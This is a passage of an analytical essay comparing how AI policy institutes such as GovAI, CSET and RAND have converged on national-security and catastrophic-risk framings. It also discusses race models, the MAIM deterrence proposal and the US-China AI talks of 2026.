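GovAI now describes its central focus as threats to security, but its work still includes the extreme risks from Dafoe's founding agenda. It wants to understand the risks AI systems pose today while "looking ahead to the more extreme risks they could pose in the future". It also supports some research on unemployment, inequality and privacy, because it thinks the remedies for many of AI's risks are intertwined.

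The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" without adding "security". Jade Leung was the British institute's chief technology officer under both names, so the British name change is weak evidence of a change in purpose.

CSET has borrowed in the other direction. In mid-September 2026 it still had a research area called "Assessment". The menu beside CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* shows that it has since renamed the area "AI Governance", the phrase in GovAI's name.

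The two institutes' reports on automated AI research show how far their concerns have converged. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI systems with "misaligned" goals and quotes a warning about human extinction. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published that September, discusses deterrence, escalation and decisive leads. Those passages could easily be mistaken for the other institute's work. But CSET's main conclusion, that automated AI research is "a potential source of major strategic surprise", still uses the language defence planners apply to events like Sputnik. The two institutes also still differ over whether "security" mainly means safety from AI systems or from rival states.

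### People

The heads of the main institutes now have much in common. Toner, who came from the AI safety community, took over CSET in September 2025. CSET still called her its interim director in April 2026 but has since dropped "interim" from her title. She also sits on GovAI's board. Matheny, whose attention to the risks of new technology had impressed Open Philanthropy, has led RAND since 2022.

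CSET's staff have changed less, and most were still unconvinced about AGI in 2025. Toner told ChinaTalk that colleagues from the intelligence agencies especially hated the idea of building a personal following on Twitter.

The author lists of the two reports are a better guide to whom each institute works with. Fourteen people wrote CSET's report, four of whom worked at CSET at the time of the workshop that led to it. The others included a doctoral student at RAND's graduate school, a former office director at DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Two more came from Redwood Research and the AI Futures Project, which both work on the dangers of advanced AI. None of the fourteen listed GovAI as an employer.

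GovAI's paper is not its work alone, since it had 22 authors and came out through a Cambridge programme on AI science and policy, according to the Korean news report 정 (2026), *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*. The authors included OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. CSET had brought safety researchers together with people from Washington, whereas GovAI worked with leading scientists and the companies. The two institutes' networks overlap but remain distinct.

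### Can AI speed up AI research?

Whether AI systems might take over the work of improving AI is the best subject on which to compare the two institutes, because both studied it within about a year. CSET had left such speculative subjects alone in 2019, but in July 2025 Toner and her colleagues held a closed day-and-a-half workshop on this one, and they published their findings in January 2026.

Both groups of authors worried about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still, and years of progress take months or less. They feared that people would understand less of what was happening inside AI companies and have less time to react. GovAI added that a small lead could become a decisive one. Even the prospect of this might start a conflict between states, and a company or branch of government with such a lead might escape the usual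 checks on its power.

CSET had to rely heavily on what people told it. One successful researcher at the workshop said that, on well-chosen tasks, AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. A company employee had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models. But Toner and colleagues cited a study in which AI tools slowed some programmers down, and they complained that the public depended on companies' patchy, voluntary disclosures.

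GovAI's paper cited figures from two AI companies. Anthropic reported that by August 2026, AI systems were completing 26% of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported that its systems routinely did research tasks that would take its staff days. These figures are close to what CSET had asked for when it listed the size and difficulty of the tasks that companies hand to AI among the most valuable things to measure. CSET had also warned that companies may share information selectively to attract investment. That warning applies here, because both figures came from companies whose senior staff co-wrote the paper.

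CSET declined to choose between four accounts of how the automation of AI research might go. In one, AI raises researchers' productivity by perhaps 20%, then tenfold, then a thousandfold, as each improvement helps to produce the next. In another, AI takes over more and more of the work, but each improvement helps too little with the next, and progress gradually stops.

The third account comes from Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science about systems with several bottlenecks. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job gets done 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If AI did 90% of the work instantly, research would speed up only tenfold. In the fourth account, progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

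CSET's workshop report said new data were unlikely to settle the matter in time. In 2025, for example, AI systems had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could take this as a sign of limited intelligence, while a believer could blame poor software that someone would soon fix. Likewise, a rising share of automated tasks might mean that the rest will follow, or only that companies automated the easy tasks first. The workshop's participants did broadly agree that an intelligence explosion was possible and that governments should start preparing.

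GovAI's researchers leaned towards the first account. They thought preliminary evidence suggested that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and the tasks that are hard to automate. According to the Korean account, they thought that within two years AI could do most complex research projects that take people months. Their caveats were similar to CSET's, however. In *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, Olson (2026) reported for Axios that they called an explosion far from certain and said that shortages of computing power or slow training runs might prevent it.

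Some of the remaining difference is probably due to the dates. Anthropic's jump from 1% to 26% happened entirely after CSET published, so CSET might be more confident today. But the jump would not answer CSET's question about whether the first quarter of the work was the easy quarter.

CSET also asked whether a system that is excellent at AI research would be good at anything else. AI companies have plenty of data about their own work and much less about medicine or manufacturing. In many fields even the best experts have to learn by trial and error, and experiments take time. If AI systems had to do the same, governments could act in the time between an intelligence explosion inside a company and its effects outside. GovAI's summary moves faster from automated research to superintelligent systems that transform many sectors of society. An official deciding how much warning to expect would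 learn more from CSET.

### What they asked of governments in 2026

The table compares the two institutes' advice on three questions. CSET's advice comes from the workshop report and its September work on tracking chips, and GovAI's comes from the summary of its September paper.

| | CSET | GovAI |
|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | Controls could slow competitors' automated AI research; timed signals are a cost-effective way to check where chips are | Nothing specific |
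| Testing and oversight of frontier systems | Companies disclose key indicators, by choice or by law; technical partnerships with CAISI; protection for whistleblowers | Auditors inside companies; compulsory reporting; concrete safety requirements for further development |
| Slowing development | No proposal to slow American companies | A speed limit on new capabilities; a way to shut down risky experiments; international agreements to pace progress |

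They were closest on disclosure. Both wanted governments to find out how much research AI was doing, how fast the systems were improving and how companies divided their research budgets, and both wanted emergency plans. CSET's authors were more hesitant to require disclosure by law. Some participants with government experience had found companies willing to share information with agencies informally, and CSET's authors feared that a strict law would give company lawyers more say over what agencies heard. If persuasion failed, they thought officials could use existing powers such as the Defense Production Act to require companies to share information privately. GovAI's authors wanted auditors working inside the companies from the start.

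The day after GovAI's paper appeared, CSET published work on locating chips by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, which is summarised on the centre's *CyberAI* page. They compared physical inspections with sending a signal to a chip and timing the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server that sent the signal. A chip smuggled from Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, could not reply to a server in Singapore in that time. The researchers found signals more cost-effective than inspections.

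A reliable way to locate chips would have an obvious use in enforcing export controls. It would also help verify international agreements on the pace of AI, and GovAI researchers wanted governments to develop tools for that in advance.

They differed most over who should slow down. CSET suggested that if AI automates AI research, computing power will largely determine how fast each organisation can go, and that "compute controls could allow the U.S. and allies to slow competitors'" progress. It also suggested that Washington might consider gathering intelligence on foreign AI companies. GovAI proposed measures that would bind American companies as well, and hoped for agreements that would let countries slow down "without fear of falling behind".

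CSET's silence about slowing American companies is weaker evidence than it looks, because the workshop did not settle on strong recommendations of any kind and CSET does not campaign for policies. The report also covered what companies should do about the risks of the systems they use internally. Still, it discussed slowing down only competitors.

Saif Khan wrote CSET's first papers on chips, explained how to keep China dependent on foreign chips, and helped to organise the workshop. He has since gone further than CSET by recommending joint work with China on safety. He is now at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy. In August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues made 23 recommendations in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* Some were about extending America's lead. They also recommended that Washington use its AI dialogue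 with China to draw up joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and prepare ways of verifying them.

In 2025, Toner had been doubtful about such talks, telling ChinaTalk that the two countries had not agreed on what the problem was or where their interests lay. She had recently attended a discussion whose Chinese organisers disagreed among themselves about whether it should cover only superintelligence.

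### What stayed apart

When she took over, Toner said CSET's mission "will remain the same". She thought many of its founding questions still applied, such as how to use AI effectively and securely, how to train enough people, and what "responsible global competition" looks like. New directors usually promise continuity, so CSET's actions in the following year are better evidence.

It supports her, because only one of CSET's ten research areas, the newly renamed one, has an obvious counterpart among GovAI's main questions. The others include supply chains, the workforce, competition and the study of rival countries. In September 2026 CSET was recruiting someone to lead its military research, who would also study foreign military technology and how commercial interests meet security needs in space. GovAI's main questions are about responsible development, regulation, international coordination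 and access to compute, and none is about how armed forces can make good use of AI.

Toner linked to four publications in her introduction to CSET's annual report. Two would have fitted CSET's programme in 2020, one on why AI chips matter and the other on China's military-civil fusion. The third was about preparing for AI agents, and the fourth was the workshop report.

CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, from September 2026, questions the race with China without adopting GovAI's view of it. The paper argues that winning the race "does not guarantee any economic, social, or military benefit", and describes six ways a country might benefit from a lead in AI. A GovAI researcher would probably agree about the limits of winning. But CSET was concerned that a lead might be useless, while GovAI's founder had worried that the race itself might kill people.

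### RAND, CNAS and SCSP

RAND shows the most convergence, with work on catastrophic risk addressed to a national-security customer. In December 2023 it started an initiative on the geopolitics of AGI, bringing together technologists, diplomats, economists, philosophers and others. According to RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, it asked them how the US government should respond if AGI emerges.

The method includes rehearsing crises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) described exercises in which someone plays the national security adviser and the other participants work out what a sudden development in AI means for the country. A later *Infinite Potential* report (Sytsma, 2026) drew on 26 games about economic disruption. Participants had to say what the government would need if it lost public legitimacy, economic stability and technical control at about the same time.

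In September 2026 RAND published a national strategy for the possible arrival of superintelligence. Its purpose, to "secure U.S. geopolitical advantage and ensure humanity's survival with agency" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 473*), combines national security with concern about catastrophic risk. Its main advice was to spend money now on keeping options open, because nobody knows which course will turn out best.

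The RAND strategists compared seven courses of action. The United States could dominate AI and suppress everyone else's, develop superintelligence jointly with China, or join a verifiable worldwide halt. In a harsher version of the halt, Washington would stop its own most advanced work and be prepared to destroy foreign programmes. The remaining three are loose coordination, faster development, and fortified settlements in case everything else fails.

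They thought the choice depended on five unknowns: how close the danger is, whether people can live alongside such systems, whether countries can restrain themselves, whether one of them could gain a decisive lead, and whether anyone could suppress a rival's programme. Dafoe was asking most of these questions in 2018. Clark judged that Washington was pursuing faster development and neglecting safety. He co-founded Anthropic and helped write GovAI's paper, so he was not a neutral reader.

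RAND's researchers don't all agree. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) considered an all-out race to AGI a serious danger to the United States. They preferred to make the country's AI industry resilient enough to survive a rival's breakthrough, as the superpowers had made their nuclear forces able to survive an attack, and they did not want to disrupt American progress. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) presented safety as a way to win. He saw countries as competing to accumulate gains from AI, minus the losses from accidents and misuse, so a country that manages risk well has an advantage.

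In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, Cibralic (2026) proposed a way to reconcile the two purposes. National leaders owe special protection to their own citizens, but they also have a duty not to bring grave harm on anyone. Cibralic argued that leaders should first rule out some strategies because of the risk of irreversible catastrophe, and can then put their own country first when choosing among the rest. They should not weigh the two duties against each other as though they were the same kind of thing. The NSCAI's commissioners had recommended a strategy for winning without first applying such a test.

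Shared danger can also change what a selfish government would choose. Suppose that racing gains a country *G* whatever its rival does, but raises by *p* the chance of a disaster in which the country would lose *L*. It then has reason to race only if *G* is greater than *pL*, so if the disaster is bad enough, it will hold back out of self-interest alone. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, studied the race between countries using much more detailed games and found that adding existential risks could create conditions for cooperation. In practice, cooperation is difficult because governments disagree about *p*.

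CNAS has moved in the same direction, though the evidence is thinner. The subtitle of its *Sovereign Agents* is "The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control", which would have been surprising on a defence think tank's report in 2018. *Superpowers and AGI* is more traditional, since it deals with how AGI might strengthen or weaken Washington or Beijing. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026) advised CAISI on agents that work for long periods without supervision. As the title suggests, CNAS wanted the government to encourage agents as well as make them safe.

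SCSP is the exception. Its stated purpose is still to help America win a competition that it expects to be decided by 2030. Its mission statement is a poor guide to everything its staff write, but it shows no sign of the dual purpose that RAND has adopted.

Security institutes have also copied one another in ways unrelated to catastrophic risk. Toner told ChinaTalk that one of CSET's founding goals was to inspire imitators and that it had succeeded, citing RAND's large programme on new technology and CSIS's translations and data graphics.

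### Why they moved

More capable AI is the best explanation for CSET's new research questions. By 2025 companies were using AI in their own research, and CSET could ask their staff about it using methods that had hardly changed. Toner's promotion to director cannot have caused the workshop, which took place two months earlier. She had also helped to run CSET since 2019, and for most of that time it did little work on AGI, so having someone from the AI safety community near the top was evidently not enough to prompt such work.

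Funding explains less of this convergence than one might expect. Open Philanthropy's AI grants to CSET appear to have ended in 2021, several years before CSET moved closest to the foundation's concerns. The foundation may still have contributed indirectly through Horizon, a fellowship programme whose first cohort it funded. Kendrea Beers, who helped organise the workshop, was at CSET as a Horizon fellow.

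Shared personnel matter more, especially at RAND. Matheny arrived in July 2022, and the AGI initiative began 17 months later. ChatGPT came out in between, so it is impossible to say how much was due to him. But few of the many think tanks that noticed ChatGPT set up an AGI programme within about a year. Matheny had long thought about such risks, and having him as director probably made RAND act sooner.

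By the time CSET published, policymakers had also come to share specialists' worry about automated AI research. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* notes that the White House's national security memorandum on AI and the EU's AI Act both highlight it as a key concern. CSET, which exists to answer officials' questions, could therefore take up the subject without changing its purpose.

Demand was only part of the reason for the workshop. Toner and colleagues wrote that outside the leading AI companies, the idea that automating AI research could have enormous consequences was "almost unheard of" in many circles, and that one reason they held the workshop was to bring in a wider range of people. CSET was raising the issue before much of its audience was thinking about it, which it had been reluctant to do in 2019.

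Politics better explains the changes in vocabulary. A think tank that wants to advise a government office has good reason to use that office's words, and in 2025 the British and American governments both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI offices. GovAI was expanding in Washington at about the same time. The vocabulary could change again under another government, but CSET's interest in automated AI research will probably last as long as companies keep automating it.

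## Does arguing from national security make catastrophe more or less likely?

People who want to prevent an AI catastrophe disagree about whether to argue from national security. Some think that a country with a comfortable lead has time to be careful, and that officials act much sooner on warnings about rival countries than on warnings about AI. Others think that warnings about rivals make every government hurry, and that this hurry is most of the danger. A formula in a short paper from Oxford expresses both arguments.

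### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a hypothetical race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Dafoe cited the paper in GovAI's research agenda to support his worry about racing.

Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

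A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, a measure of how much the team minds a rival's winning. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team is equally happy with either winner, to 1, where it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each of which knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a level just below *s* − *d*. Its AI would then work with a probability of almost *s* − *d*, so that is what it can expect from overtaking. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the runner-up can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It will therefore stay behind as long as

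*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1. This matches the paper's result.

For example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4. The runner-up could overtake with a safety level of 0.2, for an expected payoff of 0.2, but staying behind has the same expected payoff (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2), so it gains nothing by lowering its safety to overtake. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up would overtake, because its expected payoff would be 0.4 from overtaking and only 0.3 from staying behind.

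| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

The argument for keeping America ahead depends on *d*, the lead, in the fraction *d*/*e*, while the fear of a race is about *e*, enmity. A single policy can change both. If chip controls double America's lead but also make Chinese leaders mind an American victory twice as much, nobody is any safer, as the first and last rows show. The controls help only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity.

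It also matters whose enmity rises. Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, but *e* affects the result through the runner-up's choice. The leader would want to win even with no enmity, because it can always beat the runner-up while being safer by *d*. So if America leads, a speech in Washington raises the risk in this model by frightening Beijing, whatever its effect on American opinion. That makes SCSP's line about winners and losers look worse than a quiet change to a licensing rule. A believable promise about what America would do if it won, such as share the benefits, would make the race safer without reducing America's lead.

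However, think tanks may have little effect on enmity. According to Toner, the rivalry was established on both sides before CSET opened. If she is right, enmity was already high, and an adviser who talks about security adds little to it.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, the leader uses as much of its lead as it can for safety, because it has no other use for the lead. A real company may prefer to use its lead to increase sales, and a real government may want to use it to develop weapons. The argument that a lead improves safety therefore also needs a reason to think that whoever is ahead will slow down.

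The lead in the formula is the gap between the two best teams, and both may be American. If two companies in California are almost level, the country's lead over China does not slow either of them. Extra teams also raise the risk. When capabilities can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, enmity is 1 and all teams know each other's capabilities, the formula gives an average chance of disaster of 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

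Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information increases the danger in their model. With two teams and the same assumptions, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 50% if nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. This is a problem for institutes that tell governments how advanced their rivals are. But governments will assess their rivals anyway, and the information they already have may be wrong. Elsa Kania, then at CSET, told the Future of Life Institute that American assessments of Chinese innovation had sometimes swung from dismissal to the opposite extreme. A leader that underestimates its lead will cut more corners on safety than it needs to, so an accurate report can make it safer.

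The paper acknowledges other simplifications. Real teams might be unsure about one another's capabilities, feel different degrees of enmity, or respond to each other over time. The model also leaves out any government that can restrain both teams and any way of checking a rival's precautions. The paper suggests that friendlier teams could agree to take more care than the formula predicts. Such an agreement needs trust or inspection, and much of the argument in 2026 was about how to get either.

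### Who spends the lead

In September 2026, two American companies said they had slowed AI development. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also scaled back development and wrote that no amount of competitive pressure on American companies should justify recklessness.

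This is the best evidence so far for the argument from a lead. Neither of them waited for China to agree, which is easier for a company that believes it has some room to slow down. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, drew a different lesson from Altman's statement to the UN Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down before and would again. She thought it undercut the industry's usual claim to be trapped in a race. Both readings could be right, since a company may have only a little room to slow down but still more than it admits.

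The US government was less willing. President Trump told reporters that September, "Whoever wins with AI wins." His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is a reason to have a lead, but not to use it for safety. Officials had accepted the need for a lead years earlier, and their reasons did not commit them to using it that way either.

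Companies can't easily slow down together without the government either. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) describes what a joint slowdown would require. Companies would first have to agree on what to limit, which could be the abilities of new models, the computing power used for research, or the share of resources spent on building new models rather than running current ones. Someone, perhaps independent evaluators working inside each company, would then have to check that companies kept to the agreement. The government would have to remove legal obstacles, possibly including antitrust law, and impose the limits on any company that stayed out. Leicht thought that if one major developer stayed out, almost as much risk would remain as before, which is what the model predicts when the top two teams are close.

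By mid-September, nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies had signed the statement asking for tools to pace development. Singer warned that verification science was still young and that nobody yet knew what was technically possible. A country with a long lead could slow down without such tools, but one with a short lead needs them because its safety depends on seeing that its rival has slowed down too.

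### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt to combine the national security and catastrophic risk frames. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplied data to AI developers. Eric Schmidt had written four years earlier, as chairman of the NSCAI, that America must win the AI competition, but the 2025 paper argues that trying to win outright would be a disaster.

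Hendrycks and colleagues expected rivalry to make officials reckless. They feared that officials would accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind, just as some people during the cold war said "Better dead than Red", meaning that they would sooner risk nuclear war than lose to the Soviet Union. When scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the limit at three in a million. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times as large. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, "Better dead than Red" means an enmity of at least 1, and they did not consider values above 1.

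Hendrycks and colleagues rejected three existing strategies. The first was to leave developers alone, which they thought would arm terrorists. The second was a voluntary moratorium that would begin when a model showed dangerous abilities. They objected that armed forces want those abilities, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The third was a crash programme to give one country a monopoly on superintelligence. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which had heard Toner's testimony in 2019, had since proposed a Manhattan Project of this kind. Hendrycks and colleagues replied that satellites would easily spot the site, that many of the researchers would have to be Chinese, and that China would not wait for the result.

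"Superintelligence Strategy" proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. A state that makes a bid for dominance threatens its rivals whether it keeps control of its AI or loses it, so they have good reason to sabotage the project. They could begin by spying on it. If they found something alarming, they could secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail, then openly launch cyberattacks on its power and cooling systems. As a last resort, they could bomb the data centre or threaten other targets. The paper argued that a state could do little to protect itself. Building a large data centre underground would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

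In the race model, the runner-up can only overtake the leader or accept defeat, so its fear of losing makes everyone less safe. If the threat of sabotage works, the same fear gives the leader a reason to stop before the dangerous step. "Superintelligence Strategy" predicted a stalemate that would delay superintelligence and push both sides towards inspections. It suggested building data centres away from cities, agreeing which actions would provoke which responses, and using AI inspectors that report only whether a site complies.

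The rest of the strategy is closer to ordinary security policy. Governments would track AI chips as they track enriched uranium, using choke points in the supply chain to keep them from terrorists and rogue states. They would also build chip factories at home and adopt AI in their armed forces. This is hard to reconcile with deterrence. A Chinese official looking at a new American data centre would have to decide whether it was part of the competition that the strategy recommends or the bid for dominance that rivals are meant to sabotage, even though both use the same chips.

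*Against racing to AGI (2025)* treats deterrence as a promising alternative to racing, especially if there is strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage is close. The main attraction of deterrence is that it slows both sides, while racing speeds them up. But the paper also argues that sabotage would only delay AI, and that threatening it could lead to military escalation. If companies learn to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only threat left. Better computer security, which nearly everyone wants, would therefore help make a crisis very unstable.

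The comparison with nuclear weapons also has an important weakness. Nuclear deterrence threatens a response to an attack that everybody can see, whereas MAIM requires a state to attack first, based on a guess about what a training run might produce. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that some cyberattacks would be useful partly because the attacks look like ordinary bugs and so do little diplomatic harm. But they also said each side must know that the other is ready to attack, and a developer that blames its own software for a failed training run does not learn this. Secrecy also makes their claim that MAIM already exists hard to test, since a world with successful covert sabotage would look much like one with none.

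*Superintelligence Strategy* is more convincing as a criticism of an AI race than as a plan for avoiding one. But it shows that someone can argue entirely from national security and conclude that no country should try to win it.

### Lower standards for military AI

In 2018, Dafoe worried about what would happen if governments treated AI as a security matter. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argued that this was already lowering safety standards. Both worked at the AI Now Institute, which is known for criticising large technology companies, and they blamed arguments from both national security and catastrophic risk. In their view, AI companies and "AI safety" organisations use a supposed arms race with China and speculation about extinction to justify rushing unreliable systems into military use.

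They contrasted this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later pioneered the analysis of nuclear risk. Starr thought President Truman had been right to use the bomb, but he also thought that in a democracy a technologist's job ended with measuring the risk. He wanted society to decide how much risk it would accept, and engineers to design systems within that limit. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk people already accept in daily life.

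No one else has set such a limit for AI, so its developers do by default. Khlaaf and Myers West complained that these developers had also borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from engineering and given them looser meanings. They rejected the idea that a military system is safe enough if it makes no more mistakes than an average person, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. They concluded that lower standards would harm American security, since enemies could exploit flaws in models that the armed forces depend on. Military standards can also influence civilian ones, so the damage might spread to civilian systems.

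An army in a hurry can put a badly tested AI system into its chain of command today. If the system misreads a crisis, it could cause the accidental war between great powers that both CSET's founders and Dafoe wanted to prevent. This risk doesn't depend on superintelligence or on who builds it first.

Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they treat arguments about the race and extinction as always lowering standards. Hendrycks and colleagues believed in both dangers and wanted governments to keep the risk of losing control close to Compton's three in a million. Danzig's *Technology Roulette* had also used a security argument to ask for more safeguards. But Hendrycks and colleagues also called it "increasingly essential" to bring AI into military command. An official in a hurry could quote that sentence and leave out the limit on risk, which is closer to what Khlaaf and Myers West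 were complaining about.

It is also hard to know how much the arguments matter. Armed forces have long wanted new technology sooner than engineers would like. Kania said in 2019 that China's military saw the victory of AlphaGo, a Google program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, as a sign of what American AI could do for commanders. If a board game had that effect, generals may not have needed think tanks to hurry them. But a think tank can still help to set a limit. Starr's suggestion is probably the easiest in this dispute for a security institute to adopt, since it requires only that someone outside the company and the army decide in advance how often a system may fail.

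### The talks of autumn 2026

US–China talks on AI began unpromisingly. When the two governments discussed military AI in Geneva in May 2024, the US sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Tarun Chhabra, one of the two leading Americans, had helped design the chip controls. Two years later, after President Trump visited China, a Chinese spokesperson announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

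After American companies called for slower development in September, China's foreign ministry described Amodei's proposal as "fearmongering". Singer thought this partly reflected fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain China's economy, and that the position might change once Chinese companies saw more dangerous behaviour in their own models. Pakistan, a member of a new AI organisation launched by China, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg took this as a reference to the American chip controls.

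These reactions support the fear of a race. After years of export controls, governments outside the West had reason to suspect that an American proposal about safety was another way of holding them back. But the suspicion may also be convenient, because a government that wants to continue at full speed will find a reason to dismiss anyone's call to slow down.

The White House was just as hostile to global rules. Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. That week, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Amodei had asked the Security Council for a similar arrangement, a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and a system for governments to check one another's promises. Only incident notification, which resembled a military hotline, gained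 support in Washington.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington on 24 September, and the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what either side would have to tell the other. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI (2026)*, the White House said both governments had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, but the Chinese text still used the term AI.

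Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent then said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human was involved. Udinmwen pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how this would work. The promise is worth having, but Danzig's doubts about keeping a human "in the loop" also apply to it.

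Competition continued throughout, and a few days before the Shenzhen meeting the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said the competition would not affect the military agreement, and so far nobody has shown that it did. Chinese commentators had predicted that more restrictions would only push the country's firms towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could still legally buy because China was trying to build its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

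The two governments showed that they could talk about safety while competing, which an extreme version of the race argument would rule out. But neither gave up any part of its position in agreeing to a dialogue, a channel and a promise about human involvement. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's value for global competition made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

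The talks also suggest that it matters which danger a security adviser describes. Officials who refused to consider global regulation accepted a channel for incidents, because an AI system that attacks someone's network is a security problem whoever built it. Warning about such attacks gives two rivals a shared concern, while warning that the rival will dominate the world if it wins divides them. In the race model, the second warning also raises the one quantity that a larger lead has to overcome. Security think tanks have used both arguments, sometimes in the same report.

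### Evidence that would change the argument

Much of this disagreement is about facts that nobody has yet observed. The table lists some that would help.

| Question | Would favour building a lead | Would favour the fear of a race |
|---|---|---|
| What does America do with a longer lead? | Companies test for longer, and officials let them | Companies release just as fast, and officials ask for more |
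| How does China respond to chip controls? | Its developers stay behind and its officials keep talking | It builds its own chips sooner and takes more risks to catch up |
| What does China do if American companies slow down? | It keeps going and closes the gap | It slows down too, or accepts inspections |
| What do security arguments get from governments? | Binding limits on dangerous systems | Money and faster adoption, with few limits |
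| Why do armed forces skip safety tests? | For reasons unrelated to China | Because they fear China will get there first |

The third row may seem reversed. If China slowed down in response to American restraint, that would suggest that each country had been hurrying mainly because of the other, and that their race had therefore caused much of the danger. If China kept going, America would have lost its lead by slowing down and gained only a little time.

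The slowdown of September 2026 is the closest thing to a test of this question, but it is a poor one because the American companies chose how much to slow down, outsiders could not easily measure it, and the US government tightened its chip controls two months later. If Chinese developers catch up over the next year, one side will blame the slowdown and the other will say the controls led them to learn to manage without American chips.

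The incident channel may provide better evidence. Sooner or later an American company will find that one of its systems has done something dangerous that could also happen in China. Telling Beijing might prevent an accident, but it might also reveal what the system can do. If American officials use the channel anyway, they will have given up a little of their lead for safety. No government had clearly done that by the end of November 2026.
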